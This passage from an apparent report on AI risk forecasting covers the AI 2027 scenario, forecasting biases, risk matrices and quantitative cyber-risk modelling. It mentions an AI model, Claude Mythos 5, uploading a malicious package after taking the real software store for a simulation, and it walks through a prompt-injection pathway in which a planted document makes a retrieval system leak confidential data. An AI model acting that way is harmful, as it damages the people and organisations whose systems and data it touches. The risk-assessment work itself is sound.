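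Convergence Analysis also explains why planners should study factors in combination. Most people worried about AI would prefer human-level systems to arrive in 20 years rather than five. But if such systems turned out to be easy to make safe, the earlier date might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. A planner who looks at timing and safety separately will miss this. Hua and Belfield studied how EU competition law would cope with different kinds of AI development. They had 486 combinations of factors but assessed the factors largely one at a time.

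Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors with 47 possible states in total, which gives 15,116,544 combinations, too many to review individually. They instead surveyed experts about each factor and used software to find four scenarios that captured clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis cautions that these scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. CFG's method has a milder form of the same problem, because if nobody can forecast AI well, nobody can be very sure which combinations are implausible.

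### One detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story with dates and numbers instead of presenting a set of contrasting futures. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up the company's research, leading to systems far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

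The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They later added the slowdown ending to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point.

Unlike CFG, the team aimed at "predictive accuracy", but they did not think the story would probably come true on schedule. When they published it in April 2025, their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI was 2027, and their medians were later. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, the modal year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the event happens in another year or never. Many readers missed this distinction,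 and in November 2025 the team added a note about it to the first page.

### Criticism of the model behind *AI 2027*

The team published statistical models with the story, and one of them had a serious flaw. It used the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that they complete 80 per cent of the time. This was about 15 minutes at the start of the forecast. The forecasters gave roughly 40 per cent weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

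$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into less than four years, and the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The starting point makes no difference, so even an AI system that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day. On this curve, the date depends mostly on the assumed 10 per cent and very little on measurements of real systems. The team did not allow for uncertainty in the 10 per cent, though Lifland did in a later version.

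The flaw means that the model gave the story's dates less independent support than its graphs suggested, but it doesn't show that the dates are wrong. Lifland had already allowed for mistakes in the model. Its output for a superhuman coder, an AI that would outperform a company's human programmers, was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models before publication and built their own versions. They expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures on AI companies and government intervention. A year later they wrote that many of the specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

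### Revisions and results

The team moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that the dates moved earlier mainly because AI systems were getting better at long programming tasks faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then moved them earlier still. The table gives each author's median date for an automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

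| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years in eight months. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but a shift that large means readers shouldn't put much weight on any one date. Lifland's August forecast was also very wide, with a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would come after October 2070.

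The story contains dates and numbers, so people can score it. The table below draws on the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. For the computer-use test, it uses an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
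| 65 per cent on a test of using a computer by August 2025 | 62 per cent in late September, 70 per cent in early October, on a revised version of the test |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | It reached that value by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
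| China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026 | The team judged that real companies were not |

The team combined the numerical predictions into an estimate of how fast events were moving compared with the story. In February 2026 they put this at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Giving every prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team preferred to average by category. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Outsiders can check these grades against the independent *AI 2027 Tracker*, which lists the evidence for and against each prediction.

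The blog Second Thoughts raised a better objection than the one about the choice of average. Everything that happens in 2027 in the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. By the team's own estimate, that speed-up was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The 65 per cent figure came mostly from test scores and data centres.

Estimates of this number then rose sharply. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, which had seen internal data from Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the story doesn't reach until five months later. In August, even under their most aggressive forecast, the chance of so large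 a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent. They now think AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

The estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A value near the bottom of that range could remove the story's five-month lag. Still, the April 2025 story came closer on the most important quantity than a mathematical model whose authors had updated it three months earlier.

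The record so far is good for a forecast of this kind, but most of the predictions for 2025 and 2026 were easier because they extend trends that were already visible. The story's distinctive claims concern 2027 and after. It predicts that automated research will lead to superhuman systems within about a year, and that governments and companies will then respond in particular ways. The political predictions have done worse than the technical ones, which is a reason for caution about the two endings, since both depend heavily on politics.

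The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The project presents this one as the least bad plan it knows of, so it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast.

### Why detail persuades

The story as a whole is already false, because China's government did not merge the country's AI projects on schedule. This was almost bound to happen. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

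$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole scenario has an 11 per cent chance of coming true. The final outcome may be much more likely, because other routes can lead to it. A critic who disproves one step therefore rules out only that route to the outcome.

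Readers tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail. Tversky and Kahneman tested this effect, known as the conjunction fallacy, on forecasts in 1982. They asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together, although the first event includes the second.

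Experience with forecasting did not help. The researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and again showed each person only one version.

| Event in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (cause: the Soviet Union invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
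| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent (cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate for the break in relations. The increase was smaller for oil, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people already think of a price rise when they imagine a large fall in consumption. They explain the higher estimates by saying that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be once the cause had happened, and then let that higher number influence their estimate for both together.

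Another of their experiments suggests that the causal link matters. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. About 58 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because it includes only some of the men who have had heart attacks. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, the share fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers try to produce a chain of causes, which is more persuasive than a list of unconnected events.

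Some psychologists think part of the effect comes from language, because people may not interpret "probable" and "and" in the strict mathematical sense. That would make the participants less irrational, but an official who reads a vivid scenario could still overestimate its probability.

Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that people build scenarios more readily for some outcomes than for others. It is easier to imagine a plan succeeding in five likely steps than a careful plan failing in one of 50 small, unlikely ways, even if failure is just as probable. Someone who judges an AI company's safeguards by imagining particular attacks could underestimate the risk for this reason.

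### What scenario exercises do to forecasts

Philip Tetlock, one of the critics of structured techniques quoted earlier, tested scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in a 2005 book. The experts estimated the probabilities of possible futures for Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec had left, and for the Japanese economy. They then worked through scenarios for each and estimated the probabilities again.

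The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It, reprinted from a 2006 Econlib post). Before the exercise, the probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

The exercise did the most harm to "foxes", Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas, when they specialised in the country concerned. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. But these foxes could think of many ways for each future to come about, and each way made that future seem likelier. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the scenarios and so avoided the error.

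If the exercise raised the probabilities of some futures more than others, rescaling them to total 100 per cent, as in the ACH experiment with the four tribes, wouldn't correct the distortion.

Supporters of scenarios answer that Tetlock tested them for the wrong purpose. According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures a policymaker may face, not to predict. This fairly describes what the writers intend, but readers may use the scenarios differently. A minister with a limited budget has to decide which of four futures to prepare for, and will form some idea of how likely each is even if the analyst doesn't supply one.

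There is some evidence that scenarios widen people's attention. In the RAND review, papers that used structured techniques covered more outcomes, although this was partly due to the choice of scenario building. Tetlock also found that scenarios led experts to take seriously futures they had previously dismissed, which is useful for listing dangers but harmful for estimating how likely each one is.

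Considering more possibilities can also reduce overconfidence. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a vivid story makes a neglected possibility feel real enough to take into account. The finding may not apply to experienced people. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran three field experiments with professionals who were judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios made the professionals neither more nor less confident overall, but it did make them prefer investments they could adapt later. The field experiments support using scenarios to test plans more than they support using them to forecast.

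Training may prevent some of the harm. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament in which Tetlock and colleagues trained some volunteers in probability and others in scenario development, for less than an hour a year. The scenario course covered assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases, and also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, a rule that Tetlock's earlier experts had broken. In the first year, the volunteers trained in probability forecast more accurately than those trained in scenario development.

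These experiments suggest that a team that needs both scenarios and probabilities should first estimate the chance of a few broad outcomes, using base rates where they exist, and then write the scenarios. Anyone who then wants to raise an estimate because of a scenario should name the fact that justifies the change and say which other outcome has become less likely.

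## Mapping and rating threats in a matrix

Even a team with excellent scenarios can overlook a threat or spend money on the wrong one. Analysts guard against these mistakes with two kinds of table, both called matrices. A coverage matrix lists the threats an analysis should consider, and a rating matrix ranks them by likelihood and severity. Analysts can add a threat to the coverage matrix before judging how serious it is, but the rating matrix will omit any threat that nobody has listed.

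### Tables of attack techniques

The best-known coverage matrix in computer security is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE released in 2015. Each column lists techniques for one tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The "Initial Access" column, for example, includes phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. A security team can mark every technique that its software would detect and then work on the unmarked ones.

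MITRE adds techniques mainly from public reports of real attacks. This keeps out speculation, but a technique usually doesn't get an entry until someone has used it and someone else has noticed and reported it. Cells marked as covered can also mislead, because software that catches one kind of phishing may miss another.

MITRE's ATLAS has the same layout for attacks on AI systems. Its techniques include poisoning a model's training data and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). Because there are fewer known attacks on AI systems, ATLAS also draws on researchers' demonstrations, so an entry is weaker evidence that criminals use the technique.

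Jackson and colleagues point out that frameworks such as ATT&CK describe human attackers whose methods are fairly stable. They have no place for an AI system that attacks on its own initiative, and they don't show which AI abilities make which attacks possible. Phishing takes up one cell whether a gang writes ten messages a day by hand or a million with a language model. Nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described would also fit existing cells. A coverage matrix can help a team find threats, but it is a poor way to measure uplift.

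### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository covers AI risks of every kind. Peter Slattery and colleagues released it in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and have added more since. They classify each risk by cause and by domain. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release, with an "other" option for each. The domain classification sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, and divides these into more than 20 subdomains.

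Three invented examples show how the two fit together.

| Risk | Cause | Intent | Timing | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang writes phishing messages with a chatbot | Human | Intentional | After release | Malicious actors and misuse |
| A diagnostic system makes more errors for one ethnic group | AI | Unintentional | After release | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Developers leave patients' names in the training data | Human | Unintentional | Before release | Privacy and security |

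Some cases are harder to classify. Claude Mythos 5, for example, meant to upload its malicious package but mistook the real software store for a simulation, so careful people could disagree about the intent.

Slattery and colleagues searched the research literature, asked experts for further documents, and extracted the risks each document named. A risk therefore gets into the repository because somebody wrote about it, unlike most ATT&CK techniques, which are included because somebody used them. Jackson and colleagues note that many of the repository's entries overlap. If 50 entries concern disinformation and two concern attacks on shared suppliers, the difference reflects what authors have written about and is little evidence of which threat is likelier.

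Combining so many lists fills gaps. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework mentioned about a third of the subdomains, and the most thorough one mentioned about 70 per cent.

### What a full table leaves out

A full threat matrix shows only that the team covered the categories it chose. Suppose a hospital team maps four types of attacker (gangs, foreign states, dishonest staff and AI agents acting without instructions) against four targets (patient records, scanners, backups and staff accounts). Even if the team discusses and fills in all 16 cells, it will miss an attack on an outside supplier, like the one on KARTE, because it didn't make suppliers a category.

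The number of cells grows quickly as teams add categories. One more attacker and one more target raise the 16 cells to 25, and a third dimension with five methods of attack raises them to 125. Teams therefore have to choose which combinations to examine, as the research group SaferAI did with actors, targets and methods in its study of cyberattacks. They should record why they left a cell empty, since a blank could mean that the threat is impossible or that nobody has examined it.

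ATT&CK has no equivalent for biological attacks, manipulation or loss of control over AI systems. MITRE can draw on thousands of reports of computer break-ins because they are frequent and leave traces. Biological attacks are very rare, and a public table of techniques for them could itself help an attacker. The DISARM framework borrows ATT&CK's layout for disinformation campaigns, but it describes organised campaigns, not a chatbot's gradual influence on one user. For loss of control, researchers have only a few recent incidents and some laboratory tests. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI risk scenarios tend to concentrate on a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

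### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

One approach is to start with the AI system instead of a list of known attacks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, which combines a coverage table with a rating table. They favour breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

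The coverage table lists 61 aspects of an AI system and its surroundings, in four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as reason, plan or use software tools.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about dangerous subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances** are what its setting allows, such as access to the internet or to other software.
- **Impact domains** are where harm can occur, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

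Assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people rely on. They can also examine aspects in pairs, since a model that knows a lot about computer security is more dangerous if it also has privileged access to a network. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, so the version recommended for ordinary use mainly uses ten broader groups, which form only 45 pairs.

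Existing tables can supply ideas. For example, an assessor could take phishing from ATT&CK and add AI-written phishing under the system's knowledge of psychology.

For each hazard, the assessors then write a pathway from the system to the harm. They can work forwards from an ability or backwards from a disaster, as nuclear engineers do with event trees and fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the six parts of a pathway with an attack on a system that looks up documents before it answers.

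| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its own library |
| First hazard | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system stores the document |
| Propagation | It retrieves the document during a routine question and follows the instructions |
| Final hazard | It sends confidential data to the attacker |
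| Impact domain | People's privacy and security |

They don't rate this hazard, so the numbers that follow are invented. Imagine that the system answers questions from hospital staff. Over one year, the chance that an attacker gets such a document into the library is 20 per cent. If that happens, the chance that a staff member's question brings the document up is 50 per cent, the chance that the system then obeys it is 10 per cent, and the chance that nothing blocks the outgoing message is 20 per cent. The chance of the whole pathway is

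$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$$

or 1 in 500. If the leak would cost $300 million, the assessors can look up its level in the rating table. The full table has nine likelihood bands, and three of them are shown here.

| Severity band | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Level if 1 in 10 or likelier | Level if 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Level if 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
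|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | $10 million | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The leak gets level 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. (The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the bands on either side of it allow $10 million per death.)

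Suppose a red team finds that the system obeys hidden instructions 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a leak triples to 0.6 per cent, but the level stays at 4 because level 4 covers 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the hospital also removed its check on outgoing messages, the chance would reach 3 per cent and the level would rise to 5. With bands this wide, a safeguard can make a threefold difference without changing the level, so the hospital should also keep the step-by-step estimates.

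The results go into a report card, which gives the highest level found in each group of aspects and the highest level overall. It also sorts the risks by the kind of social damage they could do, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and then use the highest well-supported estimate.

Rating a system by its highest risk level prevents many small risks from hiding a large one. But finding more scenarios can only raise that rating or leave it unchanged, so a thorough assessment can make a system look more dangerous than a hasty assessment would. A system with a hundred hazards at level 4 also gets the same rating as a system with one. A table counting the scenarios in each cell helps show that difference, and a log of the assessors' reasons lets readers judge how thorough the search was.

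Specialists in high-risk industries reviewed the method and particularly liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. They also wanted exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the ratings depend on subjective judgment and may not be perfectly reproducible, and that ready-made examples may anchor assessors on familiar dangers. They don't report testing whether separate teams reach the same levels.

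### How rating matrices put risks in the wrong order

The simplest rating matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and the size of a risk is likelihood times severity. A risk with 0.51 on both scales gets the highest rating, although its size is only 0.26. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 1.0 gets a lower rating, although its size is 0.49. Someone who follows the matrix will deal with the smaller risk first.

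Wide cells can also give the same rating to very different risks. A cell for likelihoods of 1 to 10 per cent and harms of $1 billion to $10 billion includes a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $10 million. It also includes a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion, a hundred times larger.

More cells reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table, a guaranteed loss of $190 million gets level 4, while a 2 per cent chance of losing $250 million gets level 5, although its expected loss is only $5 million. Giving extra weight to disasters can't justify this order, because the two losses are nearly the same size.

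### Cox's theorem

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) investigated how far good design can prevent such errors. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. The rest include pairs that share a rating and pairs whose ratings could be in either order.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the mathematics. A less likely harm must be more severe to be an equal risk, so lines of equal risk slope downwards across the matrix. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical and can't follow those lines. Wherever two cells meet, some risks on the lower-rated side are therefore larger than some on the higher-rated side.

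Cox asked for three modest properties in a risk matrix. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small increase in likelihood and severity shouldn't turn green directly into red. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colouring has all three properties.

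| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low likelihood** | Green | Green | Green |

Even this matrix misranks some risks outside the extremes. If the bands are equal thirds, a harm that is certain to occur and has a severity of 0.33 is rated green, while a risk whose probability and severity are each 0.34 is rated yellow, though its expected harm is only about a third as large.

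In a four-by-four matrix with equal bands, a 20 per cent chance of the worst possible outcome falls in the bottom row and must be green, because the lowest band starts at zero and the same cell also contains outcomes that will almost never happen. This doesn't apply to bands that start above zero and grow by multiples. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table, a global catastrophe with a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million can get level 6 without breaking Cox's first rule. Only their bottom row, for events that are practically impossible, gets 0 throughout.

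Matrices do worst when more severe harms tend to be less likely, which is common. In the earlier two-by-two matrix, suppose that each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 has a size of 0.14 and is rated low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 has a size of only 0.09 but is rated medium. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so tossing a coin would give a better order. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

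These results treat likelihood and severity as single numbers. A practitioner who commented on Eight to Late's article objected that both are ranges of possibilities. The article's author agreed, but replied that the theorem still applies to everyone who multiplies two numbers. The objection also does little to defend matrices, because if a ransomware attack could cost anything from €1 million to €100 million, two analysts can honestly put it in different columns. Cox criticizes matrices for this too.

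### Arbitrary scores

Many organisations number the bands and multiply the numbers. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how this affected rankings in the oil industry. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their work. The three researchers reviewed 30 papers that recommended matrices and demonstrated their use. A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers and a lesser risk in the other five.

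The choice looks harmless, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two risks have these scores on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores if 5 is worst | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Scores if 1 is worst | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Worse risk if 5 is worst | A | |
| Worse risk if 1 is worst | | B |

The same risks can rank in a different order when a matrix uses a different scale. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which reversing the scale changed whether severe losses or preventing a blowout came first.

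Thomas and colleagues also moved the boundaries between bands and found that small shifts could greatly change the order of risks. In their example, the top band covers all losses above $20 million, so a $20 million loss is treated like a $50 billion one. This is a serious defect for AI risks, which range from a single fraud to a pandemic. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns against ranking by category when some risks are many times larger than others.

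### Britain's National Risk Register

Governments use matrices despite these problems. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's 2025 National Risk Register, which plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart. Officials choose a reasonable worst case for each threat and place it in one of five impact bands and one of five likelihood bands. The likelihood bands are below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25 per cent.

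The register helps officials decide what to prepare for, and it requires them to give a probability range for each threat. Each probability band is five times as high as the one below it, which suits threats whose probabilities differ widely. But a reader who sees columns numbered 1 to 5 may think the steps are equal. Moving a threat down one column can cut its probability by 20 percentage points, from 25 to 5 per cent, or by less than one point, from 1 to 0.2 per cent.

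AI companies more often set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, classes dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". This one-dimensional scale leaves out how likely anyone is to use the capability for harm. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise company frameworks for such broad categories, which they think oversimplify complicated scenarios.

### How people read the charts

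*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people that used the British register as a model. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard matrix, one with square cells, one whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. Participants answered questions about imaginary flood risks, 18 of which required them to compare risks and understand the unequal steps.

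People using a standard matrix got only about 7 of 18 comparisons right, according to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the research. Sutherland and colleagues conclude that a matrix isn't always better than text. Labels that grow with the bands (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) improved understanding, and larger cells seemed to help a little. Neither change affected whether people preferred to reduce a risk's impact or its likelihood.

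The participants were members of the public. Professional risk managers may do better, but expertise does not fully prevent mistakes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of ecologists in which 93 per cent correctly read graphs with linear scales, but only 56 per cent did when both scales were logarithmic.

Colour can distort decisions too. The Winton Centre found that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. A manager with this bias might choose a small improvement that turns a red risk yellow over a much larger one that leaves another risk red.

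### Defences and repairs

Supporters value matrices mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. But he says they keep workshops on track and prompt discussions that are sometimes more useful than the ratings. This is a good reason to hold workshops, but it gives little support for basing budgets on the matrix's colours.

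In a separate reply to critics, Julian Talbot blames poor design and vague descriptions. He objects to an oil and gas study that tried to rate "well-control issues", which could have many causes and consequences. Precise descriptions would help people choose a cell, but they wouldn't prevent the reversal of risks A and B, which happens even when everyone agrees on the scores.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies use matrices, because matrices are simple and allow comparisons between very different risks. They also warn that ratings depend on how finely risks are divided. Suppose a hospital faces a 16 per cent chance of a ransomware attack, which falls in the British register's second-highest likelihood band. If an analyst splits this risk into attacks by four gangs, each with a 4 per cent chance, all four fall in the band below, although the total danger to the hospital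 is almost the same. Companies should therefore describe all their risks at a similar level of detail.

One of their suggested repairs is to give severity more weight than likelihood. A global disaster of moderate likelihood could then rank above a very likely harm that is only major. This suits a company that puts avoiding catastrophe above almost everything else, but the company should state that value choice openly. Another suggested repair is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how weak the defences are. Assessors can inspect defences even when they can't estimate the chance of an attack, but a badly defended system that nobody wants to attack will then rank too high.

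The more radical remedy is to stop using bands. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and argues for fully quantitative methods. The book chapter *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk* recommends that cybersecurity teams make a simple substitution, replacing each part of the matrix with a number. An analyst might give an attack a 16 per cent chance this year and a probable cost of €5 million to €30 million, instead of calling it "likely" and "severe".

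Those numbers may be no more accurate than the words, but the hospital can add the four gangs' risks together, compare the total with the price of a safeguard, and later check whether attacks given a 16 per cent chance happened about 16 per cent of the time. It can still show its board the results on a coloured chart, as long as it ranks the risks by the numbers.

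## Putting numbers on scenarios

A hospital board that wants a probability and a cost instead of "likely" and "severe" needs someone to work them out. The research group SaferAI published a method for doing this in December 2025 and tried it on cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
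2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a total.

Analysts put numbers on scenarios so that evidence can prove their claims wrong. If they predict that AI will raise yearly damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, they know to look for a mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is too vague to check this way.

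### Choosing nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cybercrime. It describes each scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. Five levels of attacker (from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies), 16 critical sectors and seven methods of attack give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team merged similar sectors, rewrote the list of attack methods with cybersecurity experts and removed unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. They favoured attacks that had often happened before and dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

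The team also left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. That is sensible in a study of AI's effects, but it means readers can't use the nine scenarios to estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime on average.

### A ransomware gang without AI

In one of the nine scenarios, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang gets in through a known flaw in software connected to the internet, copies the company's data, locks its files and demands a ransom. As in the ransomware model from the first section, yearly damage is the number of gangs times attempts per gang times the chance of success times the damage per success.

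Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number from rougher figures. They started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that 200 of them were ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40 per cent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those attackers both steal and lock data, and that 29 per cent of those that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs. Lower and higher values for the same shares give a range of one to 40.

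The estimate of the number of attempts is less reliable. The team got 150 a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs. It chose 200, giving most weight to working hours. But the two higher figures assume that 10 per cent of attacks succeed, and the team's own estimate of the success rate was 6.4 per cent. At that rate, the two figures would be about 550 and 625.

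To estimate the success rate, the team divided an attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, the table of attack techniques described in the previous section. The result resembles an event tree cut down to the one path on which every step succeeds:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 6.4\%$$

The first number is the chance that the gang breaks in, and the last is the chance that it locks the files. About 15 attacks in 16 fail, even though each step looks fairly easy for the gang.

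Where attackers have two ways of completing a step, the method borrows the "or" link from fault trees, under which either way is enough. Suppose a gang can gain an administrator's powers by exploiting a flaw or by stealing a password, and each works 45 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$0.45 + 0.45 - 0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 70\%$$

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both work.

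The last quantity is damage. The team assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay, at an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. The yearly total is then

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$815{,}000 \approx \$104 \text{ million}$$

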